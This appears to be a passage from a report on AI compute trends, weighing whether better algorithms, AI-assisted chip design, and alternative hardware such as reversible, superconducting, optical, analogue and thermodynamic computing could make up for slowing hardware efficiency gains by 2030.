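Better algorithms are the most plausible replacement for lost hardware gains by 2030 because they improve quickly. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that they improve about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2- to 37-fold. At the central rate, a fivefold gain takes about 15 months.

However, forecasts already count on algorithms improving 3.5-fold a year. To make up for the lost hardware gains, they would have to improve 5.2-fold a year, and researchers would have less computing power for experiments.

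AI-assisted chip design has less time to help because, although AI can shorten the design stage, factories still have to make the chips and developers have to install them. Few designs started after 2028 will be running in large numbers by 2030. A faster design process also doesn't necessarily produce a better chip, so the relevant measurement is how a finished chip's FLOP/J or cost compares with that of a chip engineers designed without the tools, using the same manufacturing process and number format.

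If improvement has halved and AI tools then double the effective amount of chip research for the last two years of the decade, price-performance in 2030 would be only about 4% higher with *GATE*'s default setting for research spending. If the growth rate rose in full proportion to research effort, price-performance would be 49% higher. That larger gain would recover about half of the loss on a logarithmic scale, but it would require AI tools to be as good as a second worldwide research workforce, with no delay in manufacturing.

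### Hardware beyond ordinary CMOS

**Reversible logic** has advanced furthest in tests of the circuits themselves. Adiabatic circuits recover their charge by changing the voltage gradually. If the change takes 20 times as long as the circuit's natural charging time, the energy loss falls to about a tenth of the usual amount. A slower change saves more energy but reduces the clock speed.

The start-up Vaire claimed in May 2025 that its components could halve the electricity needed for many computations, but nobody had independently verified the claim yet (Kahn, 2025). A complete test chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The same saving in a GPU would equal about a year and a half of efficiency growth at 28% a year.

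The test chip is a long way from a GPU. eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy* reports that Vaire made its first chip on a 22-nanometre process and deliberately used simple logic, namely shift registers and adders. Vaire planned a second chip with competitive speed and size. In September 2026, t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* still reported that more demonstrators were needed.

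Work on newer transistors is at an earlier stage. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) simulates a 2-bit multiplier and a 4-bit comparator, and finds several losses that the gradual ramp doesn't remove. Larger circuits also need extra wires and operations to avoid erasing information. *RENESIS* (2026) describes a design tool that weighs this overhead against the energy recovered.

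The largest projected gains apply to chips very different from today's GPUs. Frank and Edwards project their roughly 400-fold advantage at about a hundredth of a watt per chip, whereas an H100 draws 700 watts. The advantage shrinks as power density rises because the circuits then have to switch faster.

Cost is a further obstacle. A hypothetical reversible GB300 with the same price and half the electricity use per operation would still cost more per operation than the ordinary chip if it ran more than about 15% slower. Only a developer with plenty of money but too little power would then want it.

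**Superconducting circuits** have lower theoretical losses but need extreme cold. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, reports on a memory bit that would use an estimated five times the Landauer limit at −269°C. The limit is about 72 times lower at that temperature than at room temperature, but even an ideal refrigerator would cancel this advantage by using about 71 joules to remove each joule of heat. With ideal refrigeration included, the bit would use five times the room-temperature limit, which is still thousands of times less than a CMOS gate uses today. Real refrigerators need several times more energy than the ideal, and a processor would need much more than one memory bit.

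*Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) combines the two approaches, using superconducting inductors in a design that recycles about 29/30 of its energy each clock cycle. Neither result is close to a processor that could train a model, let alone to volume production.

**Optical links** are much closer to use, but they save energy only on communication. Networking and related equipment add about 14% to the power that AI servers use, so even if TSMC's in-package links halved that addition, total power would fall by only about 6%.

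**Analogue in-memory computing** could in principle save more power by avoiding transfers to and from main memory. These transfers may take 27 to 43% of the power of Nvidia's recent chips, and removing them all would make the chips 1.4 to 1.8 times as efficient. It is hard to use for training, however, because the chip must rewrite the parameters at every step and small analogue errors can build up.

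The boldest claim is for **thermodynamic computing**, which uses random thermal noise in the calculation instead of suppressing it. Researchers at the start-up Extropic and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology say it could make certain AI computations up to 10,000 times more energy-efficient. IO+'s *New computer architecture aims to make AI more energy-efficient* (2026) reports that they have described the design and run simulations, and that a commercial chip seems years away.
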